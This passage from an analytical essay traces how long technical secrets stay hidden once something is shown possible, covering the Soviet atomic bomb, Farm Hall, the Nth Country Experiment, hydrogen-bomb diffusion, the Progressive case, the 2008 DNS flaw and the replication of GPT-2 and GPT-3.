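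### The same report in Washington and Moscow

The British report that helped persuade Roosevelt to explore a bomb came from a committee of six physicists in July 1941. They thought a uranium bomb might take two or three years to make. Vannevar Bush, who organised American war research, briefed Roosevelt on their findings in October. That month a Soviet agent in London passed the report to Moscow, where nobody acted on it. Holloway gave two reasons in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon three years away would not stop it. Lavrenty Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence and the secret police, also suspected a trap because his British spies' information seemed too good.

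Igor Kurchatov, who would lead the Soviet project, first saw the report about a year later. He concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Khariton and Zeldovich's 1941 calculations had already suggested that a bomb was feasible. So the leading Soviet scientists believed a bomb was possible well before Hiroshima, but their project stayed small. Holloway estimates that it had about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, in early 1945. In May, after Germany's defeat, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin to expand it, but they requested only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff.

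### What Stalin did after Hiroshima

Soviet agents also reported that the Americans planned to test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July 1945 and expected an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was roughly four times as powerful as expected. At the Potsdam conference, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet officials who were there recalled Stalin saying afterwards that his own project would have to speed up. Even so, Holloway believes that Hiroshima shocked Stalin, and he has seen no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan.

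On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree setting up a special committee for the bomb and a directorate to manage the plants. Officials began to call the bomb "Problem Number One" in internal documents. The following January, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the western part of the country. By 1951, according to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

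A rough calculation suggests that without this decision, the project would have needed almost fourteen years to reach 100,000 people, assuming it had about 1,000 and kept growing by 40% a year. It would probably not have grown so steadily. A successful experimental reactor, or a spy's report that the American test had worked, might have persuaded Stalin to spend more without any public demonstration. The end of the war also freed people and factories, although the modest request in May suggests that victory over Germany was not enough by itself.

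Besides strengthening Stalin's belief that a bomb would work, Hiroshima showed him that one bomb could destroy a city, and that a likely adversary had such bombs and was willing to use them. Holloway says Stalin wanted to build his own as fast as possible, and meanwhile to deny the Americans any diplomatic advantage from theirs. In the earlier inequality, *p* × *V* > *C*, the bombing raised both his belief *p* and the value *V* he put on having a bomb. A test in the desert, as Franck and his colleagues proposed, might have raised *p* as much but *V* less.

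Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if Truman had openly told him about the American one before using it. That makes it hard to argue that keeping the bomb's possibility secret would have stopped the Soviets from ever building one, but secrecy might have delayed their decision to put the bomb ahead of rebuilding the country.

### How much time the spies saved

Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports Holloway's view that espionage cut "months or even years" from the Soviet programme. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on a company blog, says historians put the saving at one to two years. Both are judgements about what the Soviets would have done without the documents, and the record of what they stole is still incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that the historians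 Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, about seventy years after the event, and were still waiting for files that might explain exactly what his work had been.

The material from Klaus Fuchs included measurements that Soviet scientists could not have made, because they had no plutonium. He also warned them of a property of plutonium that ruled out the simpler kind of bomb. Kurchatov wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research". He could not tell most of his staff where the guidelines came from, and many thought that another Soviet group was working on the same problems or that Kurchatov had remarkable intuition.

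Knowing the design sooner brings the first test forward only if the design is what holds the project up. An earlier section added the stages of a project together, but a country can design a bomb while it builds the plants. If *f* is the time needed to produce the fissile material and *w* is the time needed to design the weapon, the project then takes

*d* = max(*f*, *w*).

If a country starts making plutonium and designing its bomb at the same time, the slower task sets the date of the test. When the plutonium takes four years and the design takes three, stolen plans that cut the design to two years don't bring the test forward. A spy would have to shorten the time needed to make the plutonium.

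The Soviet project seems to have been short of material most of the time. In August 1945 it did not know where it would get its uranium. It later had to shut its first plutonium production reactor for a year, and it had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Some of the stolen documents dealt with reactors and enrichment, so espionage may have shortened *f* as well. But Holloway says that the Soviets, like the Americans, pursued every route to fissile material. This makes it less likely that they saved as much time as a follower could in theory save by learning which route to choose. An estimate of one to two years is plausible, but it is hard to see how the bomb's design alone could account for it.

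The stolen documents and the demonstration also made each other more useful. Beria had suspected that the early reports were false. After the Americans exploded a plutonium bomb in New Mexico and another over Nagasaki, he could be much more confident that the plans for that bomb would work. When Kurchatov and Khariton, under pressure to be quick, decided to copy the American design, they were relying on those explosions as well as on Fuchs. Separate estimates of the years saved by espionage and by proof therefore count some of the same time twice.

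Beria still distrusted his own scientists in 1949. He had stationed Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched an American nuclear test in the Pacific in 1946, several kilometres from the first Soviet test. Shortly after the explosion, Beria drove over to ask him whether it had looked like the American one.

### Uranium and people from Germany

In May 1945 a Soviet mission went to Germany to look for scientists, equipment and uranium. Khariton and his colleague Isaak Kikoin found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt and sent it home. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. It may not have saved a year on the bomb, because the production reactors needed far more uranium and had delays of their own. By then the Soviets had also found large deposits in their zone of Germany.

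American forces had taken about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the future Soviet zone before withdrawing. Groves had also arranged for bombers to destroy the German plant that made uranium metal. If a hundred tons of oxide really did bring the Soviet reactor forward by a year, removing the oxide and bombing the plant may have delayed the Soviets as much as some of the secrecy did.

The Soviets also took about 200 Germans to work on enrichment and related problems. The enrichment specialists could not have done much for the first bomb, which used plutonium. Nikolaus Riehl contributed more directly by helping to set up the production of uranium metal for the reactors. After the 1949 test, he became the only German to receive the Soviet Union's highest civilian honour.

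### Ten physicists at Farm Hall

On the day of Hiroshima, the British were recording ten German prisoners at Farm Hall, a house near Cambridge. Most of the prisoners had worked on uranium during the war, so the recordings were something like an unintended experiment on the effect of proof that an atomic bomb was possible.

The German scientists had missed or dismissed weaker evidence. Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reports that on 4 August 1945 the physicist Walther Gerlach told his colleagues that the British had asked what he knew of enemy work on uranium, and that he had answered "Absolutely nothing". But Otto Hahn remembered that scientific papers up to 1940 had shown American interest. Werner Heisenberg recalled that about a year earlier a German official had asked him about a rumour that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb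 on Dresden. He had replied, with complete conviction, that they could not have one. Samuel Goudsmit, the American physicist who questioned him in May 1945, then encouraged this belief by saying that the Americans had had more important things to do.

In German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the prisoners doubted at dinner that the Americans had built an atomic bomb, but after the nine o'clock news they began guessing how the Americans had separated the uranium-235. Within hours they had named two methods the Americans had used and one they had not, but they couldn't tell which were right. The next day Heisenberg thought that the Americans might be behind the Germans in building reactors, and that there might be money to be made from this. In fact, American reactors had already produced the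 plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki two days later.

#### Heisenberg's two explanations

Late on 6 August, Hahn asked Heisenberg how the bomb worked. Heisenberg's calculation implied a sphere of uranium 54 centimetres in radius, which he said would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out in *Bomb Apologetics* that it would weigh about thirteen tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry, and that the reasoning was also wrong. On 14 August, Heisenberg gave the other prisoners a lecture with essentially the right theory. His new radius was about a ninth of the old one, which makes the mass several hundred times smaller.

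Proof that a bomb was possible seems to have let Heisenberg correct in eight days a mistake he had lived with for years. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, drew a different conclusion in *The German Uranium Project* (2000). He argued that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb during the war and so had never needed the answer. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Bethe's view that Heisenberg "could have derived the information if he had tried". On this reading, the news gave Heisenberg a reason to do the calculation but did not help him do it.

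Meyer and Schwarz doubt that Heisenberg had a mistake to correct. In *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (2015), they point to a German army report from early 1942 that put the amount of material needed at 10 to 100 kilograms. On the evening of 6 August, Hahn asked why Heisenberg had once told him 50 kilograms and was now saying two tons. They suggest that Heisenberg suspected the British were listening and hid what he knew so that he could bargain with it later. They think he gave Hahn the wrong calculation because it was a simple way to explain a chain reaction to a chemist.

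Their evidence about the 1942 report is stronger than their explanation of what happened at Farm Hall. A month earlier, Heisenberg had laughed at the idea of microphones in the house. If he wanted to explain the bomb in simple terms, he had no need to give a friend a figure he knew was absurd. Bernstein and Cassidy found no convincing evidence that he had done the proper calculation before August 1945. Gottstein's *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) notes that Heisenberg gave figures from ten kilograms to several tons on different occasions, which suggests that he had never worked the number out carefully. But somebody in the German project had a reasonable estimate, so Heisenberg's confusion cannot be the main reason Germany had no bomb.

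The news also told the prisoners more than that a bomb was possible. They learned its power, its cost, the size of the workforce and that it used uranium. They also learned that an aircraft had carried it, which was enough to rule out a bomb containing thirteen tons of uranium. The next morning they read the newspapers eagerly for more. They also had a week with little else to do, whereas during the war Heisenberg had divided his time between two cities. There was no comparison group of physicists who had the same free week but did not hear the news.

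The Farm Hall transcripts are incomplete too. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the British transcribed only the parts they thought important, reused the recording discs, and kept most of the conversations only in English translation. The prisoners were also making excuses to one another for their failure, so the transcripts are better evidence of what surprised them than of why they had not built a bomb.

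#### What would have changed in 1942

German officials had heard that a bomb was possible. Physicists wrote to them about it in 1939, and in February 1942 Heisenberg told senior Nazis that a reactor could make a new explosive of unimaginable power. But when the physicists met Albert Speer in June, they said a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. Mark Walker's explanation, which most historians accept, is that both officials and scientists expected the war to end before a bomb could be ready.

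Amand Lucas, writing in Europhysics News (2007), contrasts this with Britain, where Frisch and Peierls's first estimate of about a pound of uranium was much too low. Their error made the bomb look easier to build than it was and helped win the project high priority. Lucas also blames Heisenberg's overestimate for Germany's lack of urgency, although the 1942 report makes that less likely. Frisch and Peierls had given their government only a calculation, but it was enough to start a project.

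The prisoners' own comments suggest that proof could have made them more willing to ask for a large budget. Heisenberg said they would not have had "the moral courage" to ask the government in 1942 for 120,000 workers. Erich Bagge, another of the prisoners, said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, the physicists would have had their heads cut off. He admired the Americans for risking so much money. An adviser who recommends an unproven weapon takes much of the blame if it turns out to be impossible. Once another country has built one, he can ask for a huge budget without that risk.

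But he may still be punished for bad engineering. Soviet scientists told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the 1949 test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but the story shows that they feared being punished for failure.

### The forecasts

The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, came four years after Hiroshima. According to the New York Review of Books, many Western officers and politicians in 1945 thought the Soviet Union was too backward to build a bomb for many years. Groves had expected it to take generations, while Franck and his colleagues had expected it to take three or four years. In *One World or None*, a 1946 book of essays by atomic scientists, Bethe and the physicist Frederick Seitz estimated that a determined country would need about five years.

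Kurchatov had better information about the Soviet project than anyone else, but he was too optimistic. He first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. The CIA erred in the other direction and, according to MiGFlug, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date weeks before the first Soviet test.

| Forecaster | Made in | Expected date of a rival bomb | Error |
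|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | 1945 | 1948–49, counting from Hiroshima | None, or a year too early |
| Groves | 1945 | Decades away | Decades too late |
| Kurchatov | Soon after Hiroshima | 1947 | Two years too early |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 | One to two years too late |
| CIA | 1949 | Mid-1953 | Four years too late |

The scientists' forecasts were much more accurate than Groves's, but Franck's nearly exact one looks better than it was. Neither he nor Bethe and Seitz allowed for Fuchs's spying. If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years and the German uranium saved up to another, they would have needed five to seven years without help. By that standard, Bethe and Seitz were close, and Franck underestimated how long the American lead would last.

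Groves was right that the engineering would be enormous, but he misjudged how much Stalin would spend on it and how much uranium the Soviets could find. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. Once the Soviets made the search a priority, they found as much as they needed.

All these forecasts assume that everyone knew, or would soon know, that a bomb worked. They are evidence of how long a rival took after a demonstration, but not direct evidence of how long it would have taken without one.

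### Countries that had proof and waited

Every government learned of Hiroshima within days, but only the Soviet Union responded with an immediate crash programme that led to a bomb. MacKenzie's starting dates, used in the earlier comparison, divide the time from Hiroshima to each country's first test into the wait before its project began and the length of the project.

| Country | Wait before starting | Length of project | First test |
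|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Under 1 year | 4 years | 1949 |
| Britain | About 2 years | 5 years | 1952 |
| France | About 10 years | 5 years | 1960 |
| China | About 10 years | About 9 years | 1964 |

Hiroshima proved publicly that a bomb was possible, yet France waited ten years to start work on one and took another five to test it. The Chinese case is less clear, because the communist government came to power only in 1949. Britain had decided to build a bomb in 1941, and its scientists had then helped the Americans make theirs, so its delay after the war did not come from doubt that a bomb would work.

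Only ten of the United Nations' 193 members have ever built a nuclear bomb, counting South Africa, which later gave up its weapons. Many of the rest could not afford the plants in 1945, and others have relied on a powerful ally or decided that a bomb would make them less safe. For all of them *p* has been 1 since Hiroshima, so only the value of a bomb and its cost can explain why they have not built one.

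This is strong evidence that proof alone doesn't lead a country to build a bomb, but it doesn't show that proof made no difference to the countries that did. Proof wasn't strictly necessary either, since the Americans and British chose to build a bomb during the war without a demonstration. The Soviets and Germans also had to decide without one, and the Soviets set up a small research project while the Germans decided against a full-scale effort. Of those two, only the Soviet Union was still free to reconsider after Hiroshima, and it did so within two weeks.

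## How long methods stay hidden once possibility is known

After 1945, most people who tried to work out how nuclear weapons are made had no help from spies and relied on libraries, the Smyth Report and the knowledge that the weapons worked. Some got surprisingly far, and the time they took gives an idea of how long a method can stay secret after a demonstration.

### Nine scientists in Philadelphia

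The University of Pennsylvania group held its seminars in the autumn of 1945 and finished a book manuscript early the next year. One member had trained as an astronomer, and the youngest was 22. In the introduction, the head of their physics department wrote that any physicist, "American, English, Russian, French, Indian or Chinese", could have learned as much from the Smyth Report and the published research.

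According to Wellerstein, the Manhattan Project's declassification office had never reviewed work by outsiders. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, saw at once that the reviewers could ask the outsiders to leave out the whole subject of how a bomb's parts come together, but that marking particular sentences would show which guesses were right. He urged the War Department to state that the outsiders' book did not involve the project's own work and say nothing else. Groves had the passage removed anyway. The head of the declassification office explained that the department would rather potential enemies worked the idea out for themselves.

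By then the group had sent out 30 or 40 copies of the manuscript and seminar notes, and their publisher had lost the list of recipients. An FBI agent suggested that Stephens rewrite it from memory. In February 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission still refused to approve the book, which was out of date by the time it appeared.

In 1951, the government released the idea that Groves had removed, to use as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were on trial for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The idea had officially stayed secret for almost six years after the bombing of Nagasaki, although Fuchs had given it to the Soviets in 1945.

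### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory hired two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that anyone could build, which the Pennsylvania group did not try to do. American analysts were worrying about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of countries would get the bomb after the first four. Dobson and Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. Robert Selden, also new to the subject, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use Livermore's computers but only unclassified sources.

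The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how Livermore tried to isolate the physicists during the experiment. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. The isolation wasn't perfect. An appendix to the final report discusses possible security leaks the three came across and what they already knew about nuclear weapons, but censors have removed the details.

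The team finished its design in December 1966, after three person-years of work over about two and a half years. The following April it staged a "hypothetical test". It had chosen the harder of the two wartime types of bomb, partly because the problem was more interesting, and said it could have finished the simpler one much sooner. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. Dobson and Selden learned only after their last briefing at Livermore that their bomb would probably have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

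They wrote that wartime Los Alamos had more people, more experience and some of the best scientists in the world. Their own advantages were knowing that a bomb could be built and having twenty years of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. The experiment cannot show how much each advantage was worth, because Livermore had no second team with the same published research that did not know a bomb could be built.

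Nobody in the experiment made any plutonium, manufactured a part or exploded anything. The final report estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. He also thought that blueprints alone would convey much less than people imagined, because much of the work relies on tacit knowledge.

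Even so, the result suggests that keeping a design secret may not delay a small country at all, since it can finish the design while it is still making its first plutonium. Design secrecy matters much more against someone who steals the fissile material, because the design may then be what takes longest. Selden later worried about this, and thought a terrorist group could build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

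### Five hydrogen bombs

Dobson and his colleagues believed their fission bomb would work without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. A two-stage hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of a fission bomb to set off a much larger explosion. Five countries had tested one by 1968.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Years between them | Years after the first American two-stage test |
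|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 (disputed) | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2.2 | 14.2 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Billaud, a physicist who helped lead the French programme, dates the Soviet bomb to August 1953, but American scientists concluded from its fallout that it was not a true hydrogen bomb. He dates China's to June 1967, when it tested a full-sized weapon, while Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, dates it to a different test six months earlier.

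The British date is the least certain, because a government can evidently claim to have demonstrated a weapon before it has one. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argues that one of the bombs Britain tested in 1957 was very probably a large fission bomb. Journalists who watched could not tell the type of bomb from its mushroom cloud, and the government published no figures. Historians usually date Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb to November 1957.

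China took just over two years to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while France took more than eight. Yet French scientists knew by 1965 that hydrogen bombs worked, what fuel they used, and roughly how large and powerful the American ones in Europe were. They also had American computers far better than any that Edward Teller could use in the late 1940s. But they lacked money and official interest. According to Billaud, the defence ministry refused to pay for the research because it preferred to fit fission weapons to aircraft and missiles. President de Gaulle accepted this until he realised that China might get a hydrogen bomb before France. In January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968.

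China, by contrast, had worked hard on the hydrogen bomb from the start of its programme. The gap between the two countries therefore mostly reflects when each government began to try, and is poor evidence of how well the secret held.

### What the fallout gave away

The first American two-stage test may have revealed part of the method as well as proving that it worked. Radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion drifts around the world and contains traces of the conditions inside the bomb. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argue in *The H-Bomb* that competent Soviet scientists could have worked out the central idea from the debris.

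Klaus Fuchs could not have given the Soviets the Teller-Ulam design for the hydrogen bomb, because he left Los Alamos in June 1946, almost five years before anyone there thought of it. In a secret history written in 1952, Hans Bethe argued that the Americans had reached the design through "a series of accidents" and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had taken a similar course.

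But the Soviets tested such a bomb only three years after the Americans. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that this was about how long he would expect the Soviets to take to study the fallout and then design and build a weapon. Herbert York also thought it very probable that the Soviet bomb would have come much later without the American test.

Nobody has shown that the Soviets learned anything this way, and Bethe admitted that he could not prove that they had. The Soviet weapons physicists Yuli Khariton and Yuri Smirnov later replied that Soviet fallout collection was not good enough in 1952 to produce useful results. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered boxes of fresh snow to look for traces of the American test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

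Bethe's argument from coincidence also has a weakness. He wrote that the discouraging American calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up. But after 1952, a Soviet physicist who got the same answer had reason to look for another approach, because someone had found one that worked. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible might therefore explain much of the Soviet speed, even if the fallout revealed nothing.

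The evidence is better for Britain. Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. The Americans gave them samples after every Soviet test because they wanted a second opinion. This is only Bethe's recollection of a conversation almost thirty years earlier, but he had to guess less than he did about the Soviets.

Vannevar Bush had foreseen the problem and urged the secretary of state to postpone the 1952 test. When he reviewed the evidence from the first Soviet fission bomb, he had been struck by how much the Americans could tell about its type and how the Soviets had made it. He wanted the two countries to agree not to test hydrogen bombs, since each would know at once if the other broke the agreement. In 1963 a treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground. Teller later complained that this had completely cut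 off what the Americans were learning from Soviet fallout.

### A hint to France

The French had at least part of the answer before they knew it was right. By early 1966, Billaud had concluded that a successful hydrogen bomb must meet a certain physical condition, but he set aside the method he proposed because his colleagues did not believe it would work. He also regretted that France, unlike its rivals, could not properly study other countries' fallout.

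French physicists found the right design for a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and Billaud credits a tip from a foreign source with speeding up the first test. According to other histories, the source was William Cook, who had been scientific director of the British hydrogen bomb tests. In these accounts, another French physicist, Michel Carayol, had already proposed the design that spring, and Cook let a French attaché know it was the one to pursue. France tested its bomb in August 1968.

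If this account is right, the British hint gave away a route secret. The French had already proposed the right design, so they only needed someone who knew the answer to tell them which proposal to take seriously. It is hard to say how much time the hint saved, since they were already under pressure from de Gaulle's deadline to try whatever looked promising.

### The Progressive case

By 1968 five governments knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the American government still kept the method from the public. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, asked Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), a book by four physicists who reviewed his article before publication, describes how he prepared it. He interviewed officials, visited weapons plants and museums, read congressional records and asked physicists whether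 his ideas were plausible. According to the book, this took six months, but Wellerstein counts two years of research.

The magazine's editors asked the Department of Energy to check the article's facts. The department replied that the article contained secrets and offered to help rewrite those parts. When the editors refused, the government sued on 8 March 1979. It argued that some of Morland's ideas had never appeared in print, and that even public facts could become secret when combined. The secretary of state warned that publication would spread hydrogen bombs and "irreparably impair the national security of the United States".

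In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication of Morland's article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He pointed out that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a simple step in their equations for a chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist had noticed for about a year. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large, sophisticated industry and imaginative scientists.

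Warren also observed that twenty-six years after the first hydrogen bomb test, only five countries had the weapon. This is weaker evidence that the idea was hard to find, because most of the other countries didn't even have a fission bomb.

DeVolpi and three colleagues thought the government was exaggerating. They found serious errors in the draft of Morland's article and none of the measurements a designer would need. They could not tell how closely his diagrams matched a real weapon, and argued that the article was almost useless to another country unless an official confirmed it. The government then confirmed it by swearing in public that his description was essentially correct. They wrote to a senator to complain about this, and the Department of Energy classified their letter. One of the four, George Stanford, did have doubts about publication, because he feared it would take away some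 of the bomb's mystique and so prompt someone to start work who otherwise would not have.

Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, was running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. He sent the entries to the Department of Energy, and the first design it classified would win. In effect he was using the censors as judges, the danger Bradbury had seen in 1946. Hansen described his own design in a letter to a senator. The department classified the letter too, but a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on 16 September 1979.

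The government dropped its case, saying that Hansen's letter had already revealed the secret. By then, *The Progressive*'s side had found that the government had mistakenly declassified a secret 1956 weapons report. The magazine published Morland's article that November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion nevertheless remains a precedent for later disputes over classified information.

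The hydrogen bomb design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised stayed out of print for about twenty-eight years, much longer than it stayed hidden from governments willing to fund a search for it.

### A flaw in the internet's address book

Researchers who look for flaws in software work much faster. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. In early 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in it that could let an attacker plant false addresses, so that someone trying to reach their bank would arrive at a fake site. He privately told the main makers of DNS software. Their engineers met secretly in March and released their fixes together on 8 July.

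Kaminsky announced the same day that a serious flaw existed, but held back the details until a conference on 6 August. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public. He wanted to give network operators about a month to install the fixes before attackers learned how to exploit the flaw.

The method of the DNS attack stayed hidden for thirteen days. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a German researcher better known as Halvar Flake, published a guess that was essentially right, although DNS was not his speciality. He doubted that public silence was gaining anyone time. A security firm that Kaminsky had briefed in confidence then posted a full explanation by mistake. It soon took the post down, but copies had already spread. Two days later, anyone could download a program that carried out the attack.

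DNS was twenty-five years old, and nobody had published this flaw before. The case fits Wiener's claim about the value of knowing that an answer exists better than much of the nuclear evidence does. But comparing those twenty-five years with the thirteen days after the announcement exaggerates the announcement's effect, because researchers already knew of related attacks and hardly anyone had been looking for this one. Somebody may also have found it earlier and kept quiet.

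They also learned more from the announcement than that a flaw existed. It named the system, and the fix showed that the problem was forged replies to requests for an address. The engineers had to release the fix for it to be useful, but they had chosen a general defence against forgery, partly so that nobody could work out the exact flaw from it.

Keeping the flaw's existence secret gave the engineers several months to prepare, while hiding only the details gave operators less than two weeks. Those days were still useful, because according to Kaminsky the share of people using his online test who were vulnerable fell from 86 per cent in the first few days to 52 per cent by 24 July.

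### Why some methods last days and others years

The cost of trying an idea, the number of people searching and the number of ideas left to try explain much of the difference. Suppose that after an announcement *N* ideas look plausible, that testing each one takes time *c*, and that *m* groups work through the list separately in random order. The first group to find the right idea will take, on average, roughly

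*T* = *cN* / (*m* + 1).

Suppose a government has twenty possible approaches to a weapon and needs six months to examine each. It can expect to search for about five years. A hint that rules out all but four cuts this to about a year. Now suppose a software flaw is announced, and twenty researchers have 400 ideas about what it is and can each test one in half a day. One of them should find it within ten days. If the announcement were so vague that it left them 40,000 ideas, they would need more than two and a half years to test them all.

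These numbers are invented, but they show why announcing that a named program has a flaw may reveal almost as much as describing the flaw. News of a bomb also narrows the search, but each remaining idea is far more expensive to check. A DNS researcher can try an attack on his own computers, while testing an idea for a hydrogen bomb requires a fission bomb, a test site and a government willing to pay for both.

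The number of searchers matters most when those who succeed tell everyone else. Dullien published his guess, so thousands of people who had not found the flaw learned of it at once. A secret that several countries know can still delay another country if they all keep it. Four governments had the hydrogen bomb by the summer of 1967, but none had published the method. France had to search almost as if it were the first, so its *m* was close to one.

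The formula also assumes that a group recognises the right idea when it reaches it, but the French case shows that this does not always happen. Groups that cannot easily test their ideas gain most from outside confirmation, such as a British scientist's hint or a censor's objection. Where ideas are easy to test, rivals don't need that confirmation, and a developer should hide the method only if it can finish something useful, such as installing a repair, within days or weeks.

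## What the spread of AI capabilities shows

Training a large AI model costs far more than checking a guess about a software flaw and far less than testing a hydrogen bomb. If the cost of trying an idea largely determines how long a method stays hidden, AI methods should stay hidden longer than the DNS flaw did, but not as long as the design of the hydrogen bomb. In the best-documented cases, rivals took four months to two years to catch up.

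### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI published only a technical paper and the smallest version, and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give people time to discuss the risks.

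OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 revealed that such a model was possible and most of how to build it. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data, so a rival knew which design to use and that making it bigger would work.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet released a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no funding, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he would publish his full-size model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to OpenAI's account of the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

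Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did release theirs later that August. Neither had worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted the published code of a similar model called Grover and left most of its settings unchanged. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google provided it. They had to rebuild the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended, without knowing exactly how OpenAI had filtered its data. They tried several times to get details from OpenAI's researchers, without success. Their model still scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran.

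OpenAI released its own full-size model in November, after withholding it for nine months. People who could not train such a model had waited about six months for an equivalent, while groups with the skill and computing power had hardly waited. The students also published their substitute for the secret dataset. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month four years later.

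It is hard to say how much the six months helped, because Solaiman and colleagues found little sign that anyone was planning to misuse GPT-2. They found people discussing misuse on public forums, which they attributed to press coverage of the announcement. This was a mild attention hazard, since the people involved understood little about the technology and had mostly lost interest by mid-May. Skilled criminals and governments would have been much harder to observe.

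The episode is even weaker evidence about the value of hiding that GPT-2 was possible. OpenAI did not know before the announcement whether other laboratories would build something similar, or how soon, and the announcement made it impossible to find out what they would have done without it.

### Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper described the design and the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. OpenAI kept the code and weights private but let people use the model through an online service.

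In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced what happened next through case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven of them met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a similar design and at least 10²³ arithmetic operations in training. He took dates, costs and team sizes from published papers where he could, questioned researchers who had built such models, and filled the gaps with his own estimates. He gave most of these estimates a 90 per cent interval, a range he was 90 per cent confident contained the true value.

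#### Seven months and two years

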